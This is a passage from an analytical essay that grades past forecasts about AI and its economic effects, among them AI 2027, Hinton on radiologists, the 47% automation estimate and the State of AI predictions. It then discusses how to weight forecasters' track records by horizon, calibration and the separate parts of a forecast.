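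The forecasts about China and open models both expected AI to be concentrated in fewer hands than it was. *AI 2027* made a smaller error in the same direction when it put its leading US company three to nine months ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project later estimated the real gap at zero to two months. All three errors could have a single cause, since Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI and may have shared a belief that a leading company could keep its advantage.

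### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. He was forecasting both what deep learning could do and when, and his advice made sense only if hospitals would also soon need far fewer radiologists.

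The advice was bad. In 2025 US hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and the Mayo Clinic had over 50% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The capability claim is harder to grade, because AI can be better than radiologists at finding one disease without being better at the whole job. US regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, many of which look for a single problem, such as a stroke or a lung nodule. Some do this as well as a specialist. A radiologist also has to notice problems that nobody was looking for, including rare ones.

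Even software that read every scan perfectly might not reduce the number of radiologists. Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans, and the rest on procedures, teaching and advising other doctors. If software took over all the reading, the same number of patients would need only 60% as many radiologists. But faster and cheaper results would encourage doctors to order more scans. If the number of patients rose by two-thirds, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, which could slow the change further.

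### The 47% estimate

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They tried to work out which occupations computers could technically take over, and said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Even so, people often cite the 47% figure as a forecast that machines would take almost half of all jobs.

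They and a group of AI researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine features of each occupation, such as how much it required manual dexterity, originality or persuasion. The model gave a probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, and "high risk" meant a probability above 70%.

If the number were read as a forecast of job losses, it would have been badly wrong so far. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025, and Todd saw no large effect of AI on employment by October 2026. But total employment is a weak test even of that reading, because people who lose one job often find another.

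The ranking of occupations tells us more:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | US employment fell by more than half |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | US employment grew |
| Mathematicians | 5% | AI has solved hundreds of open problems |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | AI can do much of the coding |

The first two rows are about employment, but Frey and Osborne tried to forecast only capability, which the last two rows cover. They treated originality as an obstacle to automation, which helped put two of the fields where AI has advanced fastest near the bottom of their list. So their estimate had problems as a technical forecast too, although its 20 years aren't over. Moving such occupations into the high-risk group would raise the 47%.

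Other economists objected to classifying whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers reported and found that only about 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Two people with the same job title can do different work, and many people in occupations classed as automatable spend part of their day on tasks that are hard to automate.

To predict how a machine will affect jobs, a forecaster therefore has to know not only whether it can do a task, but also how much of the job the task takes up, whether the machine is cheaper than a worker, whether the law allows its use, and how much demand will grow when the price falls. Hinton's advice included none of these other factors. Frey and Osborne deliberately left most of them out, but many people who quoted their work did not notice.

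### GDP and productivity

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on the whole economy by now, and they were right. Todd agreed in early 2025 and wrote in October 2026 that no large effect on GDP or employment had appeared. According to official statistics, US GDP grew by between 2% and 3% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, a normal rate. Productivity grew faster than in the 2010s, but factors other than AI could explain that.

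A forecast of "no change" would also have been right about GDP growth, so this success alone doesn't show much skill. Kokotajlo deserves more credit, because in 2021 he predicted both that AI would be in wide commercial use by 2026 and that it would not have accelerated GDP growth. A "no change" forecast gets only the second right. He also had a reason to expect no acceleration, which was that the internet had not accelerated world growth either. Electric motors, which were slow to raise factory productivity, are another precedent.

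The effect of AI would have been hard to see even if it were real. Todd reports that people used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Suppose that it cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, and that workers used all the saved time to produce more. Output would rise by

$$0.057 \times 0.25 \approx 1.4\%.$$

That is about half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT came out. US growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Spending on data centres also makes the growth figures harder to interpret, because it counts towards GDP when companies build them, whether or not anyone later uses them productively.

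Long-run forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely, and it is too early to tell which is right. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade, once adoption was widespread. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. They define productivity differently, but that explains little of the gap. If adoption is still at an early stage, neither forecast implies a large effect by 2026.

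AI adoption has changed a lot, so a "no change" forecast would do badly. Most adoption forecasts in Todd's comparison were too low. The expected share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 was 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. Kokotajlo's forecast of hundreds of millions of chatbot users was also too low. He told Collier that the real number was already in the billions, and that he had if anything slightly underestimated how far AI would spread.

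The share of firms that use AI is a looser measure, because a firm can count as a user if a few employees use AI for a few tasks. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to around 10% two years later, and it has kept rising. A forecaster could be right about this share and still be far wrong about how much work AI does.

### Two larger sets of forecasts

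The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published predictions for the following year since 2018 and graded them itself. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), 33 of the 69 graded so far were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Each has a label for its subject, which allows a comparison between fields:

| Subject | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
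|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 56% |
| Industry and media | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| Policy and geopolitics | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 36% |
| Everything else | 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 43% |

Forecasts about policy and geopolitics did worst, as Nardo would expect. But if they were as easy as forecasts about research, research would lead by at least this much by chance about 22% of the time. If partly right forecasts get half a point each, research scores 64% and policy and geopolitics score 54%. Forecasts about industry and media, most of which are about AI's use, did as well as those about research.

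Many of the political forecasts may have been only partly right because the authors put more than one claim in each. One said that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the authors found no such ruling, so the forecast got partial credit. Some of the successful political forecasts were easy, such as the one that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary promises, which was close to predicting no change.

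The grading was also generous at times. One forecast was that an AI-generated song would reach the top 10 of the main US singles chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The forecasters marked it as right, citing a song that reached number 27 in Germany. They also gave full marks to a research forecast about image recognition when a model "almost matched" the accuracy they had predicted.

The AI Digest survey asked about society as well as benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more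 attention than they did.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas. They gave 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its rating system in April 2025, so that forecast can't be scored. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise, which is a mistake about capability.

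### How far Nardo's claim holds

The pattern Nardo describes applies to people with a strong record on AI, not to forecasters in general. The typical AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected a famous mathematics problem to be solved about 28 years later than it was. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP by 2026. Many people's economic forecasts were therefore better than their technical ones, if only because the economic question was easier.

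The evidence about the people Nardo has in mind comes largely from two scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote one and led the other. Every grader knew who had made the claims and how events had turned out, and most chose which sentences to count. *What 2026 looks like* gets so much attention partly because it did well. Other people may have written equally detailed stories in 2021 that were wrong about chatbots and right about propaganda, but nobody has graded them.

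The scores also leave out the boldest part of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. His published story stops at 2026, but he later explained that he had an unfinished draft about 2027 in which AI takes over. That year would have been the hardest test of his technical and political forecasts.

Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise as politics matters more, because the 2021 story described one future while *AI 2027* came with wide ranges of dates. This is unconvincing, since *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that gives the share of China's chips that will go to one site. Nardo more convincingly points out that the AI Futures Project's models take the political response as an input rather than predicting it. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown don't show how well the team predicts politics.

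## Whether old track records carry over to AI forecasts

People often dismiss long-range AI forecasts because so many earlier forecasts were wrong. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Most long-range forecasts of the past failed.
2. They failed because of the methods behind them, or because nobody can see that far ahead.
3. Today's AI forecasts use the same methods and look just as far ahead.
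4. So we should give them little weight.

The opening premise is too coarse, because judges have scored the same forecaster anywhere from 7% to 94%, and some parts of a forecast fail much more often than others. The conclusion is also incomplete, because giving one forecast less weight means giving another more. Someone who ignores a forecast of human-level AI by 2035 still has to plan around a different forecast, such as that it won't arrive for fifty years.

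Predicted dates for human-level AI that have already passed would be wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or in 2130, so their failure doesn't help us judge which later date is more likely. It does show that the people who gave those dates were too confident, which matters if today's forecasters reason in the same way.

### Luu, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser

Luu thinks old track records do carry over to AI forecasts. Karnofsky, relying partly on Cotra's biological anchors report, had argued that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. Luu replied that research hours and stated probabilities don't help if the most important number is a guess. By Luu's account, the report's model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if computing stops getting cheaper and 88% if it becomes free. The answer therefore depends heavily on how far prices fall, and the person who estimated that was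 not a chip specialist. The report treated a ten-thousandfold improvement as conservative, but Luu saw no reason to think even that was likely. Luu would trust the model's answer no more than an open guess, since the uncertainty in an open guess is at least visible.

Luu was right that a poorly supported input could make the forecast wrong. But the input that failed was the speed of algorithmic progress, not the price of computing, and it made the forecast date too late. Anyone who expected AI later because of Luu's criticism would have moved their own forecast in the wrong direction. Luu didn't draw that conclusion, and thought 88% was too low for a world with unlimited free computing. Kokotajlo also knows AI in detail and has worked at OpenAI, which makes him more like the accurate forecasters Luu found than like most of the futurists Luu scored.

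Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but disputes that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks today's AI forecasts should do better than those of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, which were mostly off the cuff. AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised their calibration. There is little evidence that the extra effort makes decades-ahead forecasts more accurate. The energy modellers of the 1970s also worked hard, and changing the wording of a question moved AI researchers' answers by decades.

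Karnofsky's better argument doesn't depend on how much effort went into the forecasts. He says AI forecasts are worth taking seriously even if they are only as good as the three writers' casual predictions. Arb's strictest category contains difficult predictions about technology alone, with a definite date. The three writers together got 11 of these right and 7 wrong, and another 7 were ambiguous or near misses. Their hit rate is 61% if those last 7 are excluded and 44% if they count as misses. A town should prepare for a flood that has even a 10% chance of happening, so a 44% hit rate would be high enough to take AI forecasts seriously.

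It is hard to turn a hit rate into a probability that an AI forecast is right. The 44% is an average over predictions about topics like phone screens and missions to Mars, and a critic could instead choose forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI and get zero. Karnofsky also argues that this could be the most important century in history, which requires AI to have enormous effects as well as to exist. The three writers predicted technology better than they predicted its effects, so their record supports his claims about AI's capabilities more than his claims about its impact.

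Muehlhauser thinks we can learn little from the old record, partly because his colleagues at Open Philanthropy differ so much from the earlier forecasters. Many of them have had hours of calibration training and know what Tetlock's research found. The experts in Tetlock's early studies could not have known those findings, and probably few had such training. Their results, good or bad, may therefore be a poor guide to how well Muehlhauser's colleagues will do. He proposes to keep making long-range forecasts with stated probabilities and wait for the outcomes.

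Still, some comparisons avoid many of these problems. When the same people answer different kinds of question at the same time, the era and their training can't explain why they do better on one kind. Tetlock's comparison of nuclear weapons with borders has this advantage, as does Arb's comparison of technology with its effects. These comparisons can help us judge which part of an AI forecast to doubt most, though not how accurate the forecast will be. We can also check whether a forecast's inputs match current data without using a track record.

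### Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

The slow arrival of electric motors in factories is a reason to expect slow change from AI only if AI spreads in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that it will. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes longer because people have to change their habits, firms have to reorganise, and hospitals have to find out what mistakes a system makes. One of their examples is software that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades and more and more jobs to consist of supervising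 AI.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a kind of AI that might not follow this pattern, a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee and use the same documents, software and messages as everyone else. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that can do office work might itself rewrite a firm's procedures and move its data. Aschenbrenner thought the economic effect might come as a jump, because fitting weaker models into a firm takes so much work that better ones could arrive before most firms had finished.

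Over the next few years, the two views have different implications:

| What to watch | If organisations and law set the pace | If AI does the adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new AI ability to routine use in ordinary firms | Stays at several years or more | Shrinks as models improve |
| Demand for people who fit AI into firms | Keeps growing | Peaks, then falls as AI does their work |
| Medicine, law and other regulated work | Lags far behind other office work | Lags mainly where the law requires a human |
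| Productivity growth | Rises slowly | Rises sharply soon after AI can do whole jobs |

So far, people have adopted AI faster than most forecasters expected, but it hasn't had a large effect on GDP. Both views can explain this. Slow economic change while firms still need people to integrate AI doesn't show how fast the economy will change once they don't. But if AI becomes able to do whole office jobs and productivity still hardly grows for several years, that will be strong evidence against Aschenbrenner's view.

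Even if he is right about the drop-in worker, much of the old record on claims about use still applies. AI that adapts itself to a firm mainly removes one of the five causes of failure found in earlier cases, the need for complementary investment, and only where that investment is office work. It doesn't change a law that requires a doctor to sign each diagnosis, or make customers want a product they dislike. The precedents should therefore be least reliable for digital businesses that need nobody's permission.

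### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach, because small errors grow with time. How quickly they get worse depends on the subject. Forecasts of a particular day's weather lose most of their value within about two weeks, while the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study still beat simple baselines after 25 years. Luu similarly argues that guessing in 1980 that computers would keep getting smaller and faster was much easier than predicting the Arab Spring.

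Superforecasters have rarely been tested on long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the project that made them famous had horizons of one to six months. He also checked the figures in Tetlock's earlier research, which people cite to show that experts' accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked for forecasts up to 2100, which nobody can score yet. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long Term Forecasting* explains that the organisers instead scored how well participants predicted one another's views. This measures how well participants understand the group's views, which could themselves be wrong.

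Another problem with comparing short-range and long-range forecasts is that forecasters may choose easier long-range questions. In a study of grant investigators' forecasts, Prieto found that accuracy didn't vary much with horizon, but suggested that the investigators might avoid long-range questions that look hopeless.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, the economist David Rhys Bernard compared forecasts of the same outcome made from different distances in time. He used eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries. For example, a statistical model can predict deworming's effect on income after ten years from the first two years of data, which is an eight-year forecast, or from the first six years, which is a four-year forecast. The difficulty of the question is the same, so the comparison isolates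 the effect of distance. Over horizons of 1 to 20 years, the errors grew gradually and roughly in a straight line.

Bernard then calculated how much weight a forecast deserves when we combine it with what we believed before seeing it:

$$w_t = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the earlier belief, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the forecast's error at a horizon of $t$ years. The weight $w_t$ is close to 1 when the forecast is very precise and falls towards 0 as the forecast's error grows, which shifts the weight to the earlier belief.

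Bernard's write-up gives two inconsistent sets of results. A forecast's weight falls to 10% after 561 years in the summary, but after 1,600 years in the introduction. Both figures come from extending a 20-year pattern over centuries, and Bernard warns that they depend heavily on his modelling choices. The figures for 20 years are more useful. If the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon, as both sets of results imply, a 20-year forecast keeps about 76% of its weight by the summary's figures and 90% by the introduction's.

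That is encouraging, but predicting the later effects of a cash grant is very different from predicting a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the wider problem in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay that responds to the chapter, they find short-range forecasting can be informative but is fragile under "domain shift", when forecasters apply what they have learned to a new setting. This makes it risky to chain short forecasts together to reach a distant date. Someone who practises forecasting on the AI models of 2026 will face this problem if AI systems do most AI research by 2040.

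The essay supposes that skill falls exponentially, by about 5% a year, which would leave 37% of it after 20 years. This rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured the rate for AI forecasts. The essay suggests measuring it by comparing predictions made in 2010 with outcomes in 2020, and those made in 2015 with outcomes in 2025.

### AI forecasters

In 2026 AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions, most of which resolve within months. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such agents, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete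 with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He attributes the agents' success largely to how much research they can do. For example, one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

AI models' forecasts decades ahead remain untested. Researchers can't test today's models on old questions, because the models' training data includes what happened. They could, for example, train a model only on texts from before 1990 and ask it about 2015, but they would have to keep every later document out of the training data.

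*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes other gaps that matter for policy. One is in conditional forecasting, or estimating what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at this than at ordinary questions. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

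*Causal* forecasts are harder still. Suppose we ask whether unemployment will be high in 2030 if a government restricts AI in 2028. The answer might be yes because governments restrict AI when unemployment is already rising, even if the restriction itself has no effect. An AI forecaster could try to separate the restriction's effect from the existing rise by estimating every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for a machine. To test this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

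*I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal to test human forecasters, notes that most forecasting research is about what the world will look like. But people trying to improve the world need to know what difference an action would make.

Forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. An AI forecaster with an excellent record on elections may therefore deserve much less trust on questions about AI.

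### Forecasts that change what happens

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast of dangerous AI can affect what governments do about it. Suppose that AI companies have a 50% chance of automating their research by the end of 2028 if governments do nothing, and a 10% chance if governments impose a strict slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 5%, the overall chance of automation is

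$$0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 48\%.$$

Now suppose a forecaster publishes the 50% figure and persuades so many officials that the chance of a slowdown rises to 60%. The overall chance of automation falls to

$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 26\%.$$

The forecaster made no mistake about the technology, but automation by 2028 is now much less likely because people believed the warning. An auditor who looked only at the date could blame the forecaster for getting it wrong, even though the forecast helped prevent automation by then.

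A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Luu recalls that the chip industry published a roadmap based on Moore's law, and manufacturers raced to beat it. AI forecasts could have a similar effect if they lead investors to fund larger data centres.

A forecaster's original wording sometimes rules out the excuse that a warning failed because people listened to it. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began. His supporters therefore can't credit his warning with preventing the famines. A forecaster who expects to influence policy should say in advance which actions would change the outcome, and give separate probabilities for the outcome with and without those actions.

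### How to turn a record into a weight

A poor record can be a reason to widen a forecast's range. Suppose a forecaster has given many 80% ranges, but only half of the outcomes fell inside them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.9 times as wide. (An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the middle, while a 50% range extends only 0.67.)

For dates, it makes sense to apply this widening to the logarithm of the waiting time, so that the range can't extend into the past. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster expects some AI milestone in six years, with an 80% range of 3 to 12 years. Each end is a factor of 2 from six years. Widening the range by 1.9 turns that factor into $2^{1.9} \approx 3.7$, so the new range is about 1.6 to 22 years.

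| When the milestone arrives | Stated forecast | Widened forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 25% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 40% | 25% |
| 2033 to 2038 | 40% | 25% |
| 2039 or later | 10% | 25% |

The median is still the start of 2033, but arrival before 2030 and arrival after 2038 have both become more likely. The average date does move later, because the range has much more room to extend into the future than towards the present. Low confidence in a date is therefore no evidence that the event will come later. Expecting a later date requires a separate reason, such as data showing that an important input is growing more slowly than the forecaster assumed.

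A record can also show how far to move a forecast towards a baseline. If $b$ is the baseline and $f$ the forecast, then

$$\text{adjusted forecast} = b + w(f-b).$$

A weight of $w = 1$ keeps the forecast unchanged, and $w = 0$ replaces it with the baseline. Bernard's formula gives the weight when we know how large the errors are. Otherwise, an auditor can try to find the weight that would have made the same forecaster's past claims of the same kind most accurate.

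That weight is often below 1. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the effects of the programmes and treatments quite well, but forecasters overestimated them on average. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to the right weight.

But shrinking a forecast can also make it worse. The AI Digest forecast of revenue predicted only about two-thirds of the actual growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. With "no change" as the baseline, the best weight for that forecast would have been about 1.5, which moves it further from the baseline. For AT&T's forecast of Picturephone subscribers, the best weight would have been almost zero. One case is far too little evidence to set a weight, but these two show why the same discount shouldn't apply to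 every forecast.

The parts of a forecast need separate weights for the same reason. Take a made-up forecast with three parts:

- By 2031, AI will be able to do 40% of a country's work tasks.
- Five years later, people will use it for 60% of the tasks it can do.
- It will halve the time each of those tasks takes.

Together they imply that AI will free $0.40 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 12\%$ of working time by 2036. Now suppose that a simple baseline for adoption is 10% after five years, and that the forecaster's past adoption claims earn a weight of one half. The adjusted adoption figure is

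$$10\% + 0.5 \times (60\% - 10\%) = 35\%.$$

AI then frees $0.40 \times 0.35 \times 0.50 = 7\%$ of working time by 2036. The forecast impact has fallen by more than 40%, but the capability date is still 2031, because doubts about how fast firms will adopt AI are not evidence about when researchers will build it. A safety regulator worried about misuse should therefore keep planning for 2031, while a finance ministry estimating tax revenue should use the lower impact.

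The parts of a forecast aren't always independent. The 35% adoption estimate could be far too low if Aschenbrenner is right that the AI of 2031 will speed up its own adoption, or too high if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A planner could calculate the impact under each view and weigh the two results, which keeps the disagreement visible. For example, if adoption were 90% under one view and 20% under the other, AI would free either 18% or 4% of working time, and a plan based on the 11% average might suit neither case.

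Forecasters should also score each part when its date comes. If AI can do the 40% of tasks in 2031 but adoption is slow in 2033, they can lower the weight on adoption without changing the weight on capability. These early results help people who can change their plans. *Prediction*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, models someone who adjusts to a changing environment. In that model, predicting the near future can matter much more than predicting the distant future, even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain. A student who can switch subjects after two years needs a good two-year forecast more than a good forecast for 2045, while a government choosing where to build a power station has less room to adjust.
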